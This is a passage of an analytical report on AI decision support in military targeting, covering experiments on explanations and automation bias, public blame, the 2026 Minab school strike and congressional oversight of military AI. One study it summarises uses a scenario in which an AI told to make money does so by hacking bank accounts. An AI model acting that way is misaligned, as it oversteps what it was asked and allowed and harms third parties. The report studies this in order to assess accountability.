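Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who received AI advice with an explanation outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who received the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice itself. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would add about one point.

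Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment for its risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment or selective reporting. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. The effect also varied by type of explanation, from 0.11 for feature attribution to 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

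An accuracy score counts following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as equal errors, so it can hide a shift from one to the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results for correct and wrong advice separately. Explanations in ordinary language raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

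The next table applies these rates to 100 invented yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (out of 80) | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (out of 20) | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Correct decisions in total | 63.9 | 67.2 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12.0 | 12.5 |

Explanations add about three correct decisions per hundred, all because people agree more often with a system that is usually right. They do not reduce how many wrong recommendations people accept. The improvement would still be worthwhile for many civilian tasks. In targeting, rejecting a correct recommendation may let a military target escape, but accepting a wrong one may kill civilians. A defence ministry that tests explanations should therefore report both its analysts' overall accuracy and how often they accept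 wrong recommendations.

In the invented example, people would have done better still by following the AI every time, which would have given 80 correct decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI also did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI to begin with. The law of war gives another reason to keep a person in a targeting decision, because it places duties on people, but a person who can't recognise the AI's errors gives civilians little protection.

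### When explanations help

Feedback may make a large difference to whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only ten of them included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. When people had both, the combination scored 0.30 above, though the range of plausible values for this figure included zero. Feedback made no clear difference to people who had no explanations.

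One possible reason is that an explanation gives people something to learn from. A radiologist who repeatedly sees a heatmap highlight the edge of a scan and then learns that the diagnosis was wrong can start to distrust such heatmaps. But no study in the re-analysis varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that test the idea directly.

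If they are right, targeting is a difficult setting for explanations, because analysts may get little feedback on the targets they approve. Armed forces could provide some of that feedback in training by giving analysts old cases with known outcomes, including some in which the system was wrong.

Explanations also need to contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments by estimating how much useful information the explanations added to what people could work out for themselves. In one, participants had to spot deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, which most people can do by reading it, and the explanations added little new information. Researchers could have used the same calculation before the second experiment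 to predict that the explanations wouldn't help.

An image analyst can already see that a picture contains a truck, so a heatmap that highlights the truck adds little. Learning that the system relied on a ten-year-old database entry might be more useful, because the analyst could then look for a newer one.

### Time, volume and the design of the screen

In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds had both a shorter time limit and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. It is also reasonable to rely more on an adviser when the picture shows less.

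*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) used a military-style game with conditions closer to those in a headquarters. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and took suggestions from one AI for attack and another for defence. They received feedback late and were biased in judging where errors had come from. Several systems may contribute to one targeting recommendation, so an analyst could similarly lose trust in the wrong system.

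There is much less evidence about the effect of the number of recommendations. The typical study that Berger and colleagues reviewed had 30 cases in a single session, so it provides little evidence about how people judge the hundredth target of a night shift. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer because many teams worked at once and staff may have prepared some targets long before. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected combatants, were probably wrong that operators had only seconds for each decision. Without records of how long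 each check took, outsiders can't tell which experimental conditions resemble the real ones.

The design of the screen may matter as much as the explanation on it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also compared a single combined recommendation with separate recommendations for each type of data. The separate recommendations showed people more of the basis for the advice, but people who saw them corrected wrong advice less often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people believed plausible long explanations without checking their logic or accuracy. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counter excessive doubt without encouraging excessive trust.

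Other designs make people do some of the work themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. The aircraft experiments partly did this by having participants give their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst who starts from a ranked list sees the software's judgement first and may never form a separate one. If that happens, the experiments could underestimate automation bias in targeting.

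Experiments could also underestimate how readily people accept wrong recommendations because they include many AI errors, so that researchers can study how people respond. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, the AI was wrong on four of every ten puzzles. Armed forces would presumably not buy a system that failed so often. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Users of a targeting system that is right 98% of the time might therefore be less prepared for its errors.

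Kahn and colleagues also point out that their experiment covers only people who follow wrong advice. It does not cover people who fail to act because the software gave no warning, as could happen if a system did not flag a building as a school. But real targeting has protections that the experiments lack, including vetting, legal advice and more than one reviewer. Several reviewers may catch more errors than one, unless they all rely on the same output.

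### Whom the public blames

An explanation may also influence people who judge a strike afterwards. The most direct test of this is a civilian study, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), in which participants read about an AI system that helped make hiring decisions and rated how much they blamed the system, its developer and its user. When the system gave a discriminatory explanation based on gender, participants blamed the developer and the user more, but they did not blame the system more. An explanation can therefore direct attention to the people behind a system. But this explanation revealed an obvious wrong, and a heatmap of a bombed building might have no such effect.

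Other experiments suggest that people are quite willing to blame machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. The user had not asked for a crime or approved the method, whereas a commander who uses a decision-support system formally approves each target, so people might blame the commander more than they blamed this user. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, studied how 628 people assigned blame when a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm. This also differs from a person approving a recommendation.

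Military survey experiments have mostly varied the weapon or the risk rather than the explanation. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much autonomy a system had and measured support for using force, trust in the system and blame of drone operators for mistakes that killed civilians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support for autonomous weapons in similar ways across the four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. These results concern support for a weapon, which people may withdraw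 without blaming anyone in particular.

No experiment seems to have tested yet whether people who are told about a harmful strike involving a decision-support system change how much they blame the operator, the commander, the supplier and the government when the armed force explains the software's output. It is therefore unclear whether a technical explanation would make the public more likely to hold leaders responsible or to accept that the machine was at fault.

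Armed forces may assign blame differently from people answering a survey. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Its example is the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The armed forces punished some of the personnel involved, but nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. A detailed log of an analyst's clicks could similarly shift blame onto the analyst if investigators had no comparable record of the decisions that set the analyst's workload.

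Some military ethicists also worry that soldiers will take less care to prevent mistakes if they can blame the software afterwards, according to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre. More optimistic ethicists expect the software to reduce mistakes and civilian casualties.

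## What became known about the strike on the school in Minab, and who answered for it?

When missiles hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran, many people suspected the targeting software. Nine months later, the public knows a good deal about the strike, but little of it comes from the US government. Some facts come from physical evidence and a few from official statements. The US military has not published the findings of its inquiry, so most of the explanation comes from press reports that rely on anonymous sources.

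### What happened on 28 February 2026

At least two missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school that morning. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded, at the school and a pharmacy next to it. Other counts are higher, including the 168 children and 14 adults given by Iranian state media, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An internet blackout in Iran made it difficult for outsiders to check these figures.

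The physical evidence points to the United States. ProPublica reported that the open-source research group Bellingcat said on 8 March it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Iranian state media later showed fragments that Bellingcat and others identified as parts of a Tomahawk. Of the countries at war, only the United States is known to have used these missiles. The video is better evidence than the fragments, which became public through one of the warring parties, but it shows a missile landing beside the school, not on it.

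US officials have come close to accepting responsibility without doing so. Airwars notes that by June the United States had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. It had not officially admitted harming civilians.

The building had once belonged to that base, but ProPublica reports that maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. Admiral Cooper, the regional commander, testified in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) compares his testimony with archived copies of the school's website, which show it next to an IRGC compound. Whether the school was on the base or beside it affects how understandable the mistake was. Satellite images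 showed newly added walls and a separate entrance, which an analyst with recent images could have noticed.

### How the school reportedly stayed on the target list

Bloomberg investigated the targeting process in July, and the *Los Angeles Times* carried its report. According to the summary in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the United States had classified the building as part of a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database that US forces use to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used was seven years old, so it would date from about the time of the analyst's note.

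The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020, but the military still had not fixed them when the strike took place six years later. Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, about the flaws. A spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough work of its analysts.

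People reportedly had chances to catch the outdated label before the strike. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to the same sources, ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, at least some of the software worked as intended. Officials seem to have dismissed correct warnings, which is a different failure from the one in most of the automation bias experiments, where people accept a wrong recommendation.

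Under the usual procedure described in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers should have checked the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, based his account on conversations with former military leaders. Reviewers who see an anomaly can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. Reviewers who saw only old pictures would have had little reason to ask.

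It is also unclear whether the command used the optional vetting step. The Decoder notes that Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, did review targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

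Shanahan's two points concern different people. A commander can answer for not checking a target in February 2026, but successive defence officials allowed the targeting workforce to shrink and left the databases unconnected. An inquiry limited to the day of the strike would miss most of these people.

### What part did Maven play?

AI was almost certainly used widely in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports concern the campaign as a whole and do not show how the system treated the building in Minab.

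Albergotti's sources told him in March that the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the military had compiled over decades. AI at that time mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. The sources blamed the people who had failed to notice changes in satellite images or to add public information about the school to the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make such an error, since a simple internet search could have found the school.

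A later Bloomberg investigation, published in September, gave AI a larger role, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. A fiercely anti-Trump newsletter by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the causes they gave as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. AI is only one of these four causes, so the headline overstates the summary. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) gave similar causes, drawing on press reports that cited US officials. Maven had reportedly recommended the site and cut the time needed to build a target list from hours to minutes.

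These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People could have created the wrong label years earlier, and Maven could then have passed it on in a recommendation that nobody checked properly. Albergotti himself reports that Maven can suggest targets, condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and may leave reviewers unable to keep up. His article appeared before most of the reporting on the inquiry. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg may have had reasons to emphasize software or staffing decisions made above them. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

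Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Whether that is right depends on what counts as a fault. A program that reads "naval facility" in a database and ranks the building accordingly has not malfunctioned, but it may still have presented a seven-year-old classification as if it were as reliable as a recent one, or made a warning easy to dismiss. Palantir's statement does not settle whether the software had such design problems, which engineers could examine.

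Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a public dispute over limits on the use of the company's models. More generally, a company can explain a good deal about how its model works and still have no record of what a military customer did with it.

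Cooper had made the same point about human decisions in March. If that point holds for Minab, investigators should be able to ask the people who approved the target what the software showed them.

Speed also affects how many old mistakes lead to strikes. Suppose that one entry in 500 on a target list were as wrong as the one for the school. A force that struck 50 targets from the list would probably avoid all the bad entries, but one that struck 1,000 would hit two on average. This would happen even if the software added no errors, because people would be working through the list faster than they could correct it.

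Some targeting experts want more AI for this reason. The Decoder reports that they suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for people to review. This seems sensible, and it would probably have flagged the school, which had appeared on maps for 13 years. But another warning might not have helped if officials ignored the ones they already had.

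### The people who were meant to check for civilians

In 2022 the Department of Defense adopted a plan to prevent civilian deaths and improve its response to them. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on the plan, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Specialists at regional headquarters were to map where civilians lived and worked, and to check and update the no-strike list. After a strike that went wrong, they would help investigate and prepare public statements.

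Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the mission was gone by the time of the war. Central Command's team of ten had shrunk to one, though the military refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. According to press accounts of the inquiry, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site. It remains unclear whether the school was on the no-strike list.

In May 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) Office of Inspector General confirmed much of this in its *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026). According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the evaluation found that officials had made progress on the plan until 2025 and then effectively began to shut parts of it down, possibly in breach of federal law. The changes began after February 2025, when the department's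 acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army proposed major cuts. Army Times (2026) reports that the department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires the centre.

The inspector general also had trouble getting information. The evaluation found that the department had stopped investigators from observing meetings and withheld access to the tools it used to track the plan, according to *Crow, Warren Demand Answers on Dismantling of Civilian Protections by Defense Department* (Office of Congressman Jason Crow, 2026). A former head of harm assessments at the centre nevertheless told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

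The cuts probably made the error harder to catch, but nobody has shown that a full team would have caught it. Many of the former staff who say so lost their jobs or saw their work dismantled, so they have expert knowledge but also a grievance. Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. The existing rules did not protect civilians at Minab. Checking the no-strike list was among the specialists' main tasks, so they were supposed to prevent this kind of mistake.

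The cuts also affected what officials could later tell Congress. The Intercept reports that in mid-May Cooper dismissed reports of civilian casualties in Iran and said the United States had no way to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals. In an evaluation released the same week, the inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm that could have helped it do so. A commander without such records may be answering truthfully, but the officials who stopped the funding would need to explain why he lacks them.

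### Nine months of requests

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible. Two days later President Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said the matter was under investigation. On 11 March The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two unnamed US officials who said the preliminary findings attributed the attack to the United States. Another official told National Public Radio, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the military had opened a formal investigation, which would take months and include interviews with everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike.

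The military may have known enough to say more at the time. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) goes further, claiming that US officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an interest in making this claim, although it attributes it to officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry.

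Representative Jason Crow and 120 other Democrats sent Hegseth ten sets of questions on 13 March. According to the Office of Congressman Jason Crow's *Crow, 120 Members Demand Answers on School Strike in Iran* (2026), they asked what part AI had in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, and when people reviewed its output. They also asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. A yes or no to these last two questions would have settled much of the later argument about software. The members called the reply they received "completely unacceptable" and said that Hegseth was refusing to answer, according to the Office of Congressman Jason Crow's *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm* (2026).

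The investigators reportedly submitted their findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May Cooper told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June senators tried to tie Hegseth's travel budget to the release of the findings, according to NTD's *Senators Seek to Tie Hegseth’s Travel Funding to Release of Iran School*. When Trump was asked about the strike during a visit to France on 17 June, he replied, "Mistakes are made; a war is nasty." He said a report might be ready that day and referred questions to Hegseth. A week later he said, "I don't think it was us."

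By July, 25 Democratic senators had lost patience. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they told Hegseth and Cooper that there was no justification for withholding an unclassified account. They gave the two men until 20 July to do four things:

- finish the investigation and give Congress the complete, unredacted report
- provide an unclassified version that the public could read
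- submit a plan with specific measures to prevent a repetition
- brief Congress on the investigation and those measures.

In this letter, the senators asked about databases, vetting, staffing and technical safeguards, in line with what reporters had by then learned about the causes. Unlike the March letter, it did not mention AI or Maven. The senators also noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, which makes haste a weaker excuse for ignoring warnings.

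A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing". An unnamed official told CNN that the department had to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This is plausible given the history of the database. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had itself delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. A complicated cause can justify a long final report, but it doesn't justify silence on a simple question such as whose missiles hit the school.

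Crow wrote to the department again in October, amid reports that it would withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. According to Newsweek, the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, so voters had gone to the polls without information that might have affected how they judged the government. There was no sign of a release in the days that followed.

### The attempt to impeach Hegseth

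Minab also figured in two attempts to remove the defence secretary. In April, Democrats drew up articles of impeachment, published by the Office of Congresswoman Ansari, which accused Hegseth of authorising, condoning or failing to prevent uses of force inconsistent with the law of armed conflict. The articles gave the strike on the school as an example.

On 10 November Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced eight impeachment articles of his own against Hegseth. One accused Hegseth of ignoring laws that require US forces to minimise civilian casualties, and cited the strike on the school, according to Reuters' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026). The others concerned matters such as fighting in Iran beyond a 60-day limit without authorisation from Congress, and the removal of Venezuela's president. Hegseth denied wrongdoing, and Trump said he would stand by him.

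The House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 the same day to send the articles to its Judiciary Committee. *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* (Kime, 2026) reports that this ended the effort, and *GOP House rejects Hegseth impeachment effort* (Santaliz, 2026) adds that it effectively rules out impeachment in the current Congress. We can learn little about Minab from the vote, because members were deciding on a procedural motion about eight very different charges, had not seen a published report on the strike, and did not have to say whether the charge about the school was justified.

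### How far anyone has been held to account

Over Minab, the United States has gone only a short way through the steps in Bovens's definition of accountability.

Congress has been told mainly that an investigation exists and that the school stood on or beside a military site. It has not received the findings. Almost everything the public knows about the label, the unread note and the ignored warnings comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources cannot answer for the department, because no committee can summon an unnamed official and nobody can hold the department to an account of events it has never adopted.

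Officials have offered even less justification. Trump's remark that mistakes happen in war might have been the start of one, but a week later he again doubted that the missile was American. It is hard for officials to justify the strike while their government suggests that someone else carried it out.

Cooper faced questions about the school when he appeared before Congress. He had ordered the investigation into the strike, which forces under his own command carried out. CNN describes the investigation as independent, and the officers who conducted it may well have been, but they reported to the headquarters whose decisions they were examining. Senior department officials then decided when anyone outside would see the result. This is accountability up the chain of command, and it may eventually produce discipline, but no punishment of anyone involved appears to have become public so far.

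Iranian state media reported on 30 November that survivors and bereaved relatives had given evidence at the first session of a civil case in Tehran. Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) describes them as seeking justice and accountability. The court can record their testimony, but it probably cannot obtain the targeting files or make American commanders attend.

Earlier cases show that the US government can say more when it chooses to. After the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, the Obama administration apologised and offered $6,000 to the families of the dead. In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, apologised, and the strike helped bring about the 2022 civilian-harm plan. These responses had serious limits, and one can reasonably think the payments were insulting, but in both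 cases the government admitted what its forces had done.

The next table separates what technical evidence could still reveal about the Minab strike from what only officials could explain. The entries in the middle column depend on the military having kept its logs, the system's inputs and the software version it used in February.

| What is still missing | What records and technical explanation could show | What only officials could answer |
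|---|---|---|
| The state of the building's file | The label, the date of the images and any notes in other databases | Why nobody corrected the label after 2019 |
| Maven's part in choosing the site | Whether the system recommended it, how highly it ranked it, and whether a corrected label would have changed the result | Why commanders thought it safe to rely on the list |
| The warnings | Which alerts appeared, who dismissed them and how quickly | Who decided that speed mattered more, and on what authority |
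| Other targets with the same fault | How many entries relied on equally old images | Whether the military checked them before it continued bombing |
| The missing specialists | Whether anyone with that role opened the file | Why the department cut their posts before a major war, and whether it will restore them |
| Responsibility and redress | Very little | Whether the United States accepts responsibility, whom it will discipline and what it will offer the families |

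The department controls the files, so access to even the technical evidence depends on a political decision. Palantir can describe what Maven is designed to do, and Anthropic can explain how Claude works, but investigators would need the records from that strike to test either account. If senior officials keep the inquiry closed, better tools for explaining AI will not help the families or Congress find out why the school was on the list.

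## What can legislatures find out and do about military AI?

Members of Congress asked precise questions about the strike on the school in Minab, but they could not make the Department of Defense answer. Most of the questions came in letters from the minority party, which have no legal force. Legislatures also have stronger tools, some that work before an AI system reaches the troops and others that work only after something has gone wrong. Legislators can learn different things about the system from each.

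### The tools of scrutiny

Legislators approve military budgets, so they can ask about a system before anyone uses it. A budget request normally gives a programme's name, cost and rough purpose, but not how often the software is wrong. Software is also easy to overlook in a large budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, so a $1 billion software contract would be less than a thousandth of the total. Legislators can compensate by attaching conditions, such as withholding money until a ministry hands over its test results.

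A reporting duty is a law that requires a ministry to send the legislature information at fixed times or after certain events. Legislators then learn about things they would not have known to ask about. But the ministry has to report only what the law describes, so a narrow definition can leave out an important system.

Any member of a legislature can quickly send a minister written questions or letters, but the minister can answer narrowly or late. At a hearing, members can follow up on an evasive answer in public. A closed briefing may let their staff ask specialists about an AI system's error rates or test conditions. A subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, could produce logs showing what an analyst saw and who dismissed a warning. In the US Congress, the majority party generally controls subpoenas.

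Audit bodies employ specialists who can spend months on one programme. The Government Accountability Office reported problems with US target databases six years before the Minab strike, but it could not order the military to fix them. Inquiries can look further back than hearings can and trace a decision through several governments, though they often take years.

Legislatures can also try to remove the people in charge, through a vote of no confidence in most parliamentary systems or impeachment in the United States. These votes produce little information, but a minister who could lose office has a reason to answer the earlier questions properly.

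Technical findings can have political consequences, as a Dutch case shows. In 2016 a mortar shell exploded during an exercise in Mali and killed two Dutch soldiers. The Dutch Safety Board, an independent investigator, found serious failings in how the defence ministry had bought and checked the shells. Parliament could then ask the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, why her department had allowed the equipment failure. She resigned in October 2017 after a debate there.

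### What US law makes the Pentagon report

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person need not control the weapon by hand, but could assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

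Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

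The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials had been "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through review under the directive and what the outcomes were. Congress has responded by adding reporting duties to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law it passes every year.

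| Law | What the department must provide | When | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251, 2024 act | A description of any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | Within 30 days of the change | Only if a change to the directive concerns them |
| Section 1066, 2025 act | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons, sorted by the result of their review | Every year, from 2025 to 2029 | No |
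| Section 1061, 2026 act | The reason for any waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length | Within 30 days of the waiver | No |
| Section 1533, 2026 act | Briefings on a new system for assessing the department's AI models | Within 30 days of set milestones | Yes, if they have enough users |

All this information goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees. These sections don't give other members of Congress or the public a right to it.

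Section 1066 comes closest to a register of autonomous weapons. According to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, each report must separately list weapons that senior officials have approved, weapons that have received a waiver, weapons under review and weapons that failed to win approval. The department must give dates for the approvals and waivers. The report must be unclassified, but the department may add a classified annex.

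Although the section's title refers to "approval and deployment", none of the four lists has to show where US forces used a weapon, how often it failed or whom it harmed. A legislator could learn from the report that officials approved a particular drone in March without learning anything about its record in combat. The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including certain human-supervised defences against incoming missiles, so these do not have to appear among the approvals.

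Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the department to tell the committees about waivers sooner. It also adds legal reviews to the lists in the annual report, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows. The committees should now learn, for instance, which weapons failed a legal review or received a waiver from one. However, the amended wording does not require the department to share the lawyers' reasoning.

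Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but doesn't have to tell the committees if it later extends the waiver. Each annual report covers only the period since the previous one, so an old waiver that is still in force might not appear again. They recommend requiring the department to report extensions and give regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

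### Why these laws mostly miss targeting software

A program such as the Maven Smart System can influence thousands of strikes without appearing in any report on autonomous weapons. Sections 1066 and 1061 apply to weapons and technology under Directive 3000.09, which requires senior review mainly for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. If a person formally selects each target, the software that ranked the targets normally doesn't need that review. Congress has therefore asked for much more information about autonomous weapons than about the kind of software that US forces reportedly used widely in Iran.

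Section 1533 of the 2026 act may narrow this gap. It requires the department to set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must finish the framework by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it has moved beyond research and testing. Maven should easily qualify, since every combatant command has licences for it.

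This would be the first of these duties to cover a large decision-support system. But Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no minimum standard of performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They also question the threshold, because some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A targeting tool that 40 specialists use for the most sensitive strikes might not need an assessment, while an office assistant with 500 users would. Even if the department meets its deadlines, it will finish the first assessments almost two years after the Minab strike.

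The committees will receive briefings on the team's progress, but members would have to ask for the assessments and would need to know what to look for. For example, they might ask how Maven's recommendations change when a building's label is ten years out of date.

The way the military buys software also makes the software harder to follow. Tech Policy Press notes that lawmakers acted against a subscription model for missile defence, in which companies would own the system and license it to the Pentagon. It adds that they did not address the spread of the same model in surveillance and targeting, including Maven. Under a subscription, a committee can approve a fee for a product that the supplier later changes substantially. The committee could ask for notice of major updates, as it does for changes to the directive, but none of the four sections requires this.

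The 2026 act also created a steering committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI (section 1535). Congress asked for a report by 31 January 2027 but gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. The department had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but by the end of June no public material showed whether it had done so. The law did not require an announcement, so the lack of one does not mean the department missed the deadline. But outsiders can learn little about whether a duty is being met when its only required product is one report. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or two members can keep such work going.

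### The proposals for 2027

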